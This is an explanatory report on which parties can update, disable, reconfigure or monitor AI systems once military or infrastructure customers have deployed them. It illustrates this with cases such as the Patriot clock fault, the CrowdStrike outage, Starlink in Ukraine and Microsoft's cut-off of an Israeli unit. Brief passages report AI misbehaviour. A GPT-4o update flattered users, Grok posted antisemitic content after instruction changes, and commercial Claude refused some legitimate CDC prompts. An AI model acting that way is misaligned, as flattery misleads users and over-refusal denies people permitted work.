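# Who can update, disable or modify an AI system after a military or infrastructure customer has deployed it

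## Who can change a fielded AI system, and how delivery decides it

A power company or an army that buys an AI system rarely gets sole control of it. The company that developed the model (the vendor) may still be able to replace it, switch it off or forbid some uses, and may be the only party able to repair it. These powers matter most once the system is fielded, meaning the customer has accepted it and relies on it daily. Where the model runs and who can access the machine largely determine how many of these powers the vendor keeps.

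Suppose a regional grid operator uses an AI model to rank its control-room alarms. At two in the morning, the shift supervisor notices that the model has been ranking every alarm from one substation as trivial. Engineers renamed the equipment there a week ago, and the new names resemble nothing in the vendor's training data. An overloaded line could go unnoticed. Someone has to repair the system, stop it, or decide that the night shift is safer with a faulty aid than with none. Who can do each of these?

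Utilities already use tools like the one in this invented case. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes how machine learning can give control-room staff recommendations in real time. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents SEA-IT, an alarm tool that has US Department of Energy funding and runs an AI model on the operator's own premises. King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities also use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service. New York's regulators were worried enough to open an audit of AI use at gas, water and electric utilities on September 17, 2026, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

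### What can change in a delivered model

A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Training sets the weights and running the model only reads them, so a delivered copy does not learn from the requests it handles or change with age. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the copies of Anthropic's model Claude in military use are static in this sense, and that an update means training a new model, or version, to replace the old one completely.

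A model can lose accuracy even when its weights stay fixed. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies for infrastructure operators, warns of this drift, which occurs when a model receives data unlike its training data, for instance after an operator alters a process. The substation model has this problem because it was not updated when the grid changed.

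Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same, because a working system contains more than the model. Someone writes the standing instructions that accompany every request, and filters may block certain requests or replies. The model may also use connected data, such as sensor readings or an equipment list, and anyone who edits that list changes what the supervisor sees on the screen. In the alarm case, adding the new names to the equipment list might fix the fault in minutes, without any training. Going back to the last accepted version (a rollback) would not help, because the older model would not recognise the names either.

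Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse, filter or flag requests. The vendor trains some of them into the model's weights, so every copy includes them. The rest are separate programs, which whoever runs the surrounding software can adjust or leave out. The commercial version of Claude has both kinds. The version for national security customers keeps only a limited monitor, which scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

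### Five powers and the parties that may hold them

Control over a fielded system consists of five powers. The power to update is the power to supply a change, from a corrected data file to a new version, and put it into service. The power to disable includes cutting off an account, withdrawing a version and triggering a kill switch, which is a built-in way to shut the system off remotely. The power to retrain or reconfigure is the power to adapt what the vendor has delivered, either by further training that changes the weights or by editing the instructions, filters and data around them. The power to restrict uses by contract relies on a usage policy, a set of terms stating what the customer may not do. The power to observe use means access to requests, replies and logs. Without it, a vendor has little chance of discovering a breach of its policy and may not learn of a fault unless the customer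 reports it.

Besides the vendor and the customer, intermediaries can often change a fielded AI system. An integrator, which may be a defence contractor or a software firm, builds the model into a larger system and usually writes the instructions and connects the data. A cloud host may run the model on its own machines.

The vendor's home government can also intervene, through either the vendor or its customers. CISA warns operators that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's orders even when they conflict with the operator's interests. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude at once, while the Department of War gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products. The department probably allowed more time because removing a model that other software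 depends on is harder than blocking a website.

### Four forms of delivery

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the vendor's servers and the customer sends requests over a network. The vendor holds the weights and runs the filters, and can change either for all its customers at once. If the grid operator has bought its alarm tool this way, the supervisor calls the vendor. The vendor's engineers can examine the faulty rankings, if the contract lets them see the data, and correct the instructions within the hour. The utility's staff can only turn the tool off and read the raw alarm list, or edit whatever settings the vendor exposes. They cannot keep an old version that the vendor has decided to replace, and they lose the tool whenever the connection fails.

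A third-party cloud host can limit a vendor's access to its own deployed model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs other companies' models in a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* describes how it copies a vendor's software into accounts that the vendor cannot enter, so the vendor sees neither logs nor customers' prompts. If a utility's system failed, the vendor's engineers could not see what had gone wrong until the utility sent them examples. The host could fix its own machines but not the model. The utility or its integrator could make the quickest repair, because it controls the instructions and the equipment list.

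The separation has exceptions. Some models require a setting that lets the host keep usage data and share it with the vendor, according to AWS's *Data retention*. In *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, security analysts at Securosis criticize this as the end of the guarantee that had drawn regulated customers to the service. That goes too far for customers who can do without those models, because choosing the setting does not by itself make every model share data. Separately, AWS may scan automatically for breaches of its own policies or the vendor's, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

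The host also decides when to retire a version. After the end-of-life date in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, requests to that version fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the vendor, and nobody moves the customer to a newer version automatically. A utility that overlooked the date would lose its alarm ranking without any fault in the model. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* confirms that the partner sets these dates, which may differ from Anthropic's own. Some vendors keep some control over retirement. Under the European edition of AWS's *Model lifecycle*, customers get six months' notice for most models, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's retirement terms, which include exceptions for safety or compliance.

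A North American grid operator may not be free to choose either of these hosted forms, because the mandatory security standards for the power grid assume that the operator owns and controls its critical systems, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). NERC, which writes the standards, stated in December 2024 that they rule out compliant cloud use for "some systems", and some smaller power-plant operators already run control centres in the cloud, according to Folkerth's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (2026). A slide in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US energy laboratory NLR, therefore overstates the restriction when it says that no cloud service is allowed. Folkerth belongs to the team drafting an alternative set of standards, which operators could adopt system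 by system and would have to adopt for any system with a cloud component. The team aims to finish by the end of 2027, and as of August 2026 the new rules were not in force, according to the training company HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026). For now, a large control room would probably keep its alarm model on site.

In that case the vendor or integrator delivers the weights and the customer runs them on an isolated network. The supervisor's own engineers can stop the model, correct the equipment list or keep using the tool for every other substation without anyone's permission, and nobody outside can switch it off. Repairs to the model itself are slower. A vendor that discovers a flaw can only warn the customer and send a replacement, which the customer should put through acceptance testing (its own trials before a new version enters service). A customer that holds the weights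 still needs tools, suitable data, skilled staff and a licence that permits retraining before it can change the model itself. Claude's military deployment falls between this form and the cloud-hosted one. The model reaches the Department of War through partner platforms, Anthropic has no access to the running copy, and the department and the cloud providers test each version before use.

The last form is a model embedded in a device or weapon. CISA describes industrial controllers that run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies or balance loads, and it notes that some equipment with built-in AI needs an internet connection to work. The customer's contract is normally with the device maker or the prime contractor, and the customer may never have dealt with the company that trained the model. If the alarm model is inside such a unit, the supervisor may find no setting that turns off the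 AI and leaves the rest running. The equipment names may also be locked in the unit's software, in which case the supervisor has to wait for a package from the maker to correct them. CISA advises operators, before purchase, to obtain control over disabling AI features, ask whether the product can run without the vendor's cloud, and require notice when the vendor learns that the AI can give improper advice.

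The table shows who usually holds each power. A contract can move almost any of them.

| Power | Vendor's servers | Third-party cloud host | Customer's isolated network | Device or weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Vendor | Vendor supplies, host installs, customer chooses among available versions | Vendor supplies, customer tests and installs | Device maker or integrator supplies, often with the customer's consent |
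| Disable | Vendor; customer can stop using it | Host, sometimes on the vendor's terms; customer can stop using it | Customer, unless the product contains a kill switch | Customer if the device has a separate control; maker if the device needs its servers |
| Retrain or reconfigure | Vendor retrains; customer edits the settings it can reach | Customer or integrator edits instructions and data; retraining only where the host offers it | Customer or integrator, within the licence | Device maker or integrator |
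| Restrict uses by contract | Vendor, with filters to enforce the terms | Vendor and host, with the host able to enforce | Vendor or integrator, with no technical means of enforcement | Device maker or integrator, through the sale contract |
| Observe use | Vendor, within the contract | Host; vendor only where data sharing applies | Customer | Customer; maker if the device reports back |

### The case for vendor control and the case against it

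The safety argument for vendor control starts with the vendor's knowledge of the model. The vendor trained it, has tested it more widely than any single customer could, and may hear of the same failure from many customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's limits on military use to the Department of War by saying that they came from an understanding of how its models behave and fail. A vendor that runs the model can also fix it for all its customers at once and stop misuse as it happens. Customers on isolated networks must each receive, test and install a fix, and the vendor has to rely on their promise to follow the usage policy because it cannot check. The argument is stronger for defects in the model than for faults like the one at the substation, where the utility's engineers know more than the vendor does.

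The operational argument against vendor control is that the customer is responsible for the grid or the mission and cannot wait for an outsider. A remote service can fail when its network link does, and staff who rely on it may lose the skill to work without it, so CISA wants every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency needed Anthropic and its partners to resolve the problem. Military buyers also object to any outside veto over operations. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon wants rights to modify and upgrade its AI systems with or without the original contractor, after years of vendor lock, the inability to change or repair a system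 without its first supplier. The Pentagon's standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while a disagreement is pending. Utilities generally lack this protection because, as Trope observes, commercial contracts seldom contain such a term.

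## Updates sent by the vendor: fast repairs and shared failures

A vendor exerts control over a deployed system mostly by sending updates. Because an update can reach every site within hours, it can quickly fix a dangerous flaw everywhere or, if it is faulty, disable every site. Whether the flaw or the update is the greater risk depends on how well the vendor and the customer test the update before it enters service, and on who can stop it along the way.

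### The path of an update

Suppose several utilities report that the alarm model makes mistakes whenever engineers rename equipment. A repair starts when someone finds the flaw, and it can stall at that stage if a utility doesn't share its logs or the vendor withholds what it has found. If the vendor decides to fix the flaw, its engineers train a new version on a wider range of equipment names. Unless the customer can retrain the model itself, only the vendor can decide whether and when to do this.

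The vendor then tests the new version, perhaps by running it on last year's alarms and comparing its rankings with those of experienced operators. The vendor's release manager can stop an update that does badly, and so can an outside certifier if the product needs one. If the version passes, the vendor signs it with a secret key. This digital signature is a code that lets the customer's machine confirm that the file came from the vendor and that nobody altered it on the way. Whoever holds the key can refuse to sign, and a machine that requires a signature will then reject the file. The signature doesn't show that the update works well.

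The update may take seconds to arrive over a network, or days by courier to an isolated site. A cloud host can hold it back, the customer's firewall can block it, and an exporting government can withhold it from an allied buyer. On an isolated network, the customer decides whether to install it, normally after acceptance testing. Some rules require that testing to be repeated after a change. A contract can also require both parties to approve the installation. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor installs the new version by directing requests to it, and the shift supervisor may first learn of the change from an unfamiliar ranking on the screen.

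After installation, whoever can see the logs has to monitor how the new version behaves. If the vendor or the customer then wants to roll back the update, it needs a copy of the old version and access to the machine. A utility that runs its own copy can restore last month's model in minutes if it saved the file, while a customer of a hosted service has to ask the vendor to restore it.

### A repair that arrived a day late

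On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery guarding the air base there did not engage the Scud because a software fault had made the system look in the wrong part of the sky. The Army had finished a corrected version of the software nine days earlier. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, traces the fault and the delay in delivering the correction. GAO's auditors checked the Army's explanation against the program code.

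When a Patriot radar detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to predict where it will be at the radar's next look, and examines only that area, called the range gate. The system's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on and stored the count as a whole number. The computer had to convert this count into seconds, but a tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, so its 24-bit registers could not hold the exact result. The conversion lost slightly less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick.

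An hour contains 36,000 ticks, so the error after one hour was about 0.0034 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it had reached 0.3433 seconds, a large error for a target travelling at five times the speed of sound. GAO calculated the effect for a range of running times.

| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
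| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot had been running for about 20 hours, its gate had shifted by 50 percent and it could no longer track a Scud. The battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours.

The fault had been harmless in the Patriot's intended use, which was to defend Europe against aircraft while moving every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews kept the system in one place and left it on. American crews had little chance of discovering the problem because the Patriot had no built-in data recorder and their commanders refused to attach portable ones, fearing that these might shut the system down. Israeli crews did use recorders. Their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, the Army office that maintained the software, on February 11 and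 showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours of running.

The office built and released a correction in five days, on February 16. The software took another ten days to reach Dhahran because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in a war zone. It arrived on February 26, the day after the attack. Crews also had to shut a battery down for an hour or two to install a new version, which the Army asked them to do six times during the conflict.

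A restart would have worked in the meantime. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the clock error below three hundredths of a second, with less than five minutes of lost cover a day. But nobody told the crews how often to restart. On February 21 the office warned them that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said a software change was on its way, but it did not define "very long." Officials assumed that no one would run a battery long enough for it to fail. They could have calculated the limit, because the shift grew in proportion to time, so 20 percent after eight hours means 50 percent after 20. GAO found that they never used the Israeli data to do so.

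A freshly restarted battery might still have missed the Scud, but it would at least have been tracking it. The case also involved none of the commercial conflicts that complicate most arguments about vendor control. The maintainers belonged to the same army as the crews, wanted them to have the repair and refused them nothing. The crews still suffered from depending on a distant office for both the software and the knowledge of how it failed. An exact warning could have reached them in minutes, so it would have been a better first response than the update.

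### CrowdStrike's faulty file

The Patriot office's problem was slow delivery, but CrowdStrike, an American security company, could send updates to its customers' computers almost instantly. Its Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each computer to detect attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the entire machine.

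CrowdStrike updated its sensors in two ways. It released new sensor software, including the AI models in it, in numbered versions. Between versions, it sent small files of detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content, so that sensors could recognise new methods of attack. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, said the company released 10 to 12 of these updates every day.

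CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one such file failed. In February 2024 a new sensor version introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that supplied data to those rules provided only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule of this type that the company tested or released that spring accepted anything in the 21st field, so no sensor tried to read the missing value.

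On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. The company's checking program, written on the mistaken assumption that sensors would have 21 values, approved the file. When sensors tried to read the 21st value, they read past the end of the list into invalid memory, and Windows crashed. The sensor's AI models played no part in the crash.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were offline for those 78 minutes were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than one percent of the total, but many of them belonged to organisations that run essential services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800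 more, hospitals cancelled surgery, and emergency call centres were disrupted, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports. At the congressional hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

The company withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but this protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The others were stuck in a crashed state, and at first a technician had to repair each one by hand. A congressman from rural Mississippi pointed out that some of his constituents could have waited days for someone with the right skills. Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, dates the first automated repairs to July 22, three days after the crash. By July 29, ten days after the crash, about 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online.

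Many of those customers believed they had some control over updates. CrowdStrike let them keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind the latest sensor, so that others would encounter any new fault first. But this setting applied to sensor software, not to Rapid Response Content. A hospital that had stayed two versions behind therefore still received the faulty file if its older sensor already had the new rule type. Microsoft's certification covered each sensor version as tested with the content files current at the time, so it could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

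The company had exempted these files from its staged releases because it classed them as data, but an update to them still crashed computers. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the files were "not code" and that CrowdStrike had since begun to treat them as code, which he did not think was standard in the industry. A contract for an AI system can leave the same gap. If it gives a utility the right to approve every new "model version", the vendor may still be able to rewrite the model's instructions without approval.

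CrowdStrike also had an earlier failure to learn from. Swalwell reminded the hearing that a bad update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in increments and built a way for computers to return automatically to a working state. Seventeen years later, CrowdStrike was still sending content to all its customers "in one session", as Meyers put it.

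CrowdStrike now sends content to a series of widening groups, starting with its own machines, and can withdraw a file before the next group receives it. Through the settings in CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy*, customers can choose early access, general release, or general release after a delay of up to 72 hours. They can also pin a type of content to a chosen version or pause it, but they cannot pause content that CrowdStrike considers critical to the system. Meyers said the company could not overrule these choices to force an urgent update through.

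That gives the customer real control that the vendor used to hold, but Meyers warned that a customer who waits goes without the newest information about threats. An operator that delays updates by 72 hours because it fears another July 19 will also get protection against new attacks three days late.

### Changes to hosted models

The vendor of a hosted model doesn't have to visit damaged machines and can usually undo a change remotely. The best-documented examples involve consumer chatbots, because their makers had to explain failures that millions of people had seen.

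OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect, and on Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Patriot crews lacked a stopgap like the instruction change, which OpenAI could apply everywhere at once.

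OpenAI had combined several changes to the training in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful alone, but together they weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated evaluations before its release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could confirm their impressions, so it relied on the good results and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a release.

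OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they all shared one default personality. A person who relied on the old behaviour could not keep it. An alarm model on a vendor's servers could change overnight in the same way. A shift supervisor would find it harder to detect that the model had become too agreeable than that it had crashed.

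The troubles at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came from changes to instructions alone. At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, someone altered the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for Grok's behaviour in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After the May incident, the company promised stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring and public release of Grok's instructions.

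Less than two months later it had a worse failure. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 reintroduced old instructions for Grok, including one not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and another to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Staff noticed on the morning of July 8 and ran experiments to find the lines responsible. xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

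Publishing the instructions had not helped anyone foresee this. The software developer and blogger Willison found that the line about political correctness never appeared in the published history, which xAI updated by hand. The company, now called SpaceXAI, still lists a public collection of Grok's prompts. A customer could use such a list to follow changes, but only if the vendor automatically publishes every prompt it puts into service. Otherwise the customer relies on the vendor's staff to remember to publish each change.

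These accounts come from the companies themselves, which had reasons to describe their failures as isolated mistakes. xAI never said who made the change in May. Even by these accounts, each vendor had a review process that either missed the fault or failed to stop the person who introduced it. A customer that could test and veto updates might have caught some of these changes, but customers of hosted services usually can't do either.

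### When to release an update in stages

A vendor has to weigh the risk of a late repair, as at Dhahran, against the risk of a faulty update, as with CrowdStrike. A simple calculation can help by comparing two options: sending an update to every site at once, or sending it to a small group first and waiting to see what happens. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a vendor has an update for N sites, the update has a probability p of being faulty, and a faulty update causes a loss of c at each site that receives it. Releasing the update everywhere at once has an expected loss of pNc. Releasing it first to a share f of the sites reduces this to pfNc, assuming the first group reveals the fault and the vendor then stops the release. Staging therefore reduces the expected loss by p(1 − f)Nc.

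Waiting has a cost as well, because the old flaw remains in place at the other sites. Let λ be the chance per day that this flaw does harm, d the number of days that the other sites wait, and L the cost of the harm. The expected cost of the delay is roughly λdL. Staging is the better choice when

p(1 − f)Nc > λdL.

Suppose the alarm vendor has 200 control rooms as customers and updates ten of them first, so f is 5 percent. It estimates a 2 percent chance that the update is faulty and a cost of $500,000 for each failure. Staging saves 0.02 × 0.95 × 200 × $500,000, or $1.9 million, on average. The update corrects a minor ranking error that has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of contributing to a $20 million accident, so a three-day wait costs 0.001 × 3 × $20 million, or $60,000, on average. The vendor should release in stages because the saving is much larger than the cost of waiting.

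Now suppose the flaw is a security hole and attackers have started to use it. The daily chance of harm rises to 10 percent, and everything else stays the same. Three days of delay now cost 0.1 × 3 × $20 million, or $6 million, while the trial still saves $1.9 million. (Multiplying the daily chance by three slightly overstates the risk, but the exact figure of about $5.4 million leads to the same decision.) If the choice is between a three-day trial and none, the vendor should send the update to everyone immediately.

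With these numbers, the vendor does better to shorten the first stage than to skip it, even during an attack. A 12-hour trial would cost $1 million and still save $1.9 million, and the cost would equal the savings only at a delay of about 23 hours. The first stage can be shorter still when a fault appears quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers almost at once, so if the company had first sent it to one computer in a hundred and waited two hours, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

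Many faults in AI models are harder to see, so the assumption that the first group will reveal them is doubtful. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group, and the group liked it. If the first group has only a chance q of revealing the fault, the saving is multiplied by q, and the 12-hour trial above is worth running only if q is greater than about 53 percent. For an update that crashes computers, q may be close to one within an hour. But if an alarm model has become slightly worse at ranking rare faults, ten control rooms might see nothing unusual in 12 hours, or in a month. Waiting longer then adds little unless someone also tests the model on recorded examples of the rare faults.

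The formula also understates the case for caution because it counts 200 simultaneous failures as 200 times as bad as one, when they are probably worse than that. Utilities lend each other crews and equipment in an emergency, but they cannot do so if all of them are in trouble. In July 2024 customers everywhere needed technicians on the same morning.

A temporary safeguard changes the answer with less effort than any adjustment to the schedule. If operators can disconnect the vulnerable function or work from the raw alarm list, λ falls and the vendor has more time to test. Restarting a Patriot every eight hours would have lowered λ, so the people waiting for the Army's correction would have been in far less danger even if it had arrived no sooner.

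The vendor and the customer each have only part of the information needed to decide how long to delay an update. A vendor with many customers usually learns first that attackers are using a flaw. The customer knows better how much harm a failure would do and whether its staff could manage without the system for a night. A delay that a utility chose when there were no attacks may be too long once one begins, and if the vendor cannot override it, someone at the utility has to be on duty to change it.

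Every operator would prefer to let others find the faults in an update, but if all of them choose the longest delay, nobody finds any until the delay ends. Meyers recommended early access for test machines and a longer wait for critical ones. A utility can follow that advice by keeping a spare workstation on early release and feeding it the same alarms as the control room. If the spare's output starts to differ from the control room's, the operators on shift are still using the old version.

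## Remote shut-off and withdrawal of service

A customer that distrusts an update can often delay it and keep using the old version, but if someone outside stops the system altogether, the customer can't use the old version either. How much the customer loses, and for how long, depends on how the system is stopped.

### Four ways to stop a system

A kill switch, or built-in disabling command, works only if the maker includes the code for it before delivery and can later connect to the product to trigger it. Buyers can rarely prove that a complex product contains no such code, so official denials that the F-35 fighter has a kill switch have not ended the suspicion. The Pentagon has also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude.

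A vendor that runs a service on its own servers can shut it off without special code by refusing requests from one account, one device or everyone in a region. This changes nothing inside the customer's equipment, so the vendor can restore service as quickly as it cut it off.

A system can also stop working because its licence or digital key expires. The product checks the expiry date against its own clock, so this method works even on an isolated network. It can also cut off a customer when nobody has decided to do so. On December 6, 2018, the British mobile network O2, which served about 32 million users, lost its data service for most of a day. Ericsson, its supplier, blamed an expired certificate in the network software.

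A government order forces the vendor to use one of these methods and can override any notice period in the customer's contract.

| Method | How fast it acts | What the customer notices | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in command | Seconds, if the device has a connection | The device stops, sometimes with a message | Other equipment; data inside the device may be out of reach |
| Closed account or region | Seconds to minutes | Refused requests or a lost signal, which can look like an ordinary fault | The hardware, local copies and anything outside the closed account or region |
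| Lapsed licence or key | On a date fixed in advance | Warnings, if the vendor built them in, then lost functions or a refusal to start | Anything from nothing to everything except updates |
| Government order | Hours, for a hosted service | A sudden loss of service, perhaps without a reason | Products outside the order, and usually copies on the customer's own machines |

### Solar inverters that their makers can reach

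An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters stay connected to their maker's servers so that the maker can diagnose faults and update the software. The maker can also use this connection to shut the inverters off.

In November 2024 someone in China disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters in May 2025. Reuters could not establish how many units stopped or whether the shutdown disrupted any grid. The shutdown led to a dispute between Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, and Sol-Ark, an American inverter company. Trade reports linked the shutdown to sales rights, because owners saw a message that their Deye-branded unit was not allowed in their country. If those reports are right, the motive was commercial, and households lost solar power because of a distribution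 agreement they had never seen.

Reuters also reported that US experts had taken Chinese inverters and batteries apart and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not list. A utility can block an inverter's internet connection with a firewall, but a cellular radio would bypass it. If the radio is unlisted, the buyer cannot know who can reach the machine. The report relied on two unnamed people, who identified neither the makers nor the number of units. An unlisted radio doesn't prove a plan for sabotage, since a manufacturer may use one circuit board in several products and document it badly.

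The danger to a grid comes from stopping many inverters at once. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve power to cover the sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. In a 2025 report for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV warned that an attacker who controlled that much solar capacity could seriously affect the European grid. If a home inverter supplies 10 kilowatts in full sun, 300,000 of them supply 3 gigawatts. SolarPower Europe estimated that Chinese-made inverters served more than 200 gigawatts of European capacity, so an attacker would need to control about 1.5 percent of that capacity.

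Lithuania's parliament responded to this risk in November 2024 by banning remote control of solar, wind and battery sites larger than 100 kilowatts by companies from countries that Lithuania considers a threat, including China. The law applied to new sites from May 1, 2025, and gave existing ones another year. Owners may keep Chinese inverters if they remove the maker's control over them, for example by having another company manage the connection. The law is meant to protect the grid, although the choice of countries is political. The threshold leaves a large gap, because the law would cover none of the 300,000 home inverters in the calculation above. Owners who cut the connection may also wait longer for software fixes. Other rules let operators cut a vendor's connection themselves when they see a threat.

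### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence branch, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Much of the material was stored in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate.

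On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled a set of services, including some cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's account. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including its cybersecurity work. It could limit the shut-off to the unit because it knew which subscriptions belonged to it.

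Microsoft learned of the breach from journalists. Smith said the investigators had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's files, which the company's privacy commitments protect. In May 2025, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it had no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It had also acknowledged that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers.

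The delay weakened the measure further. Smith's announcement came fifty days after the newspaper report, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. An Israeli official said that the loss of service had not damaged the army's capabilities. So the vendor caused no sudden failure mid-operation, but it did little to protect the people in the recordings. An immediate shut-off would have protected them more, but it would have posed a greater risk to any lawful work that used the same accounts.

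Microsoft was enforcing a rule meant to protect civilians, but it was also under pressure after months of protest from employees and activists over its contracts with Israel. The evidence from its own records makes the decision easier to defend than one based on the protests alone.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has used Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since 2022 to direct drones, aim artillery and communicate where it has no other secure network. SpaceX can choose which areas and terminals get a signal, and over four years it has used that control for very different purposes.

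*Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025) summarises a Reuters investigation into the first known case of such a shut-off. Reuters found that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, ordered staff to cut coverage over parts of southern Ukraine in September 2022, as Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the area. He reportedly feared that Russia would respond to a Ukrainian advance with nuclear weapons. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) recounts that surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery units lost the link that helped them aim. Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson that November.

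Musk has denied giving the order, and a SpaceX spokesperson called the Reuters reporting "inaccurate", according to dev.ua. Musk does acknowledge a related decision about Crimea. He refused to support a Ukrainian attack on Russian warships there after talking to senior Russian officials, because he feared a "mini-Pearl Harbor", according to an account of his biography in SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023). Musk says that Starlink had never covered the area and that he declined an urgent request to extend it. Refusing new coverage takes nothing away from a customer that knows where the existing coverage ends, but a crew that didn't know would have found out when it lost contact with its drone.

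Whatever happened at Kherson, in the Crimean decision Musk, the head of a private company, weighed the risk of a wider war against his customer's military plans. Avoiding nuclear escalation is an extremely serious safety purpose, but it involves a political judgement that governments normally make. Musk also had no special knowledge of Russian intentions of the kind a vendor has about a defect in its product.

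In February 2026 SpaceX used its control over Starlink terminals at Ukraine's request. Russian troops had been importing terminals through third countries and registering them under other people's names since at least 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). By the end of 2025 they were attaching the terminals to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the front. SpaceX could not solve this by cutting off service to a region, because both armies were using the same kind of terminal within a few kilometres of each other. A list of banned terminals would not have worked well either, since nobody knew all the Russian ones.

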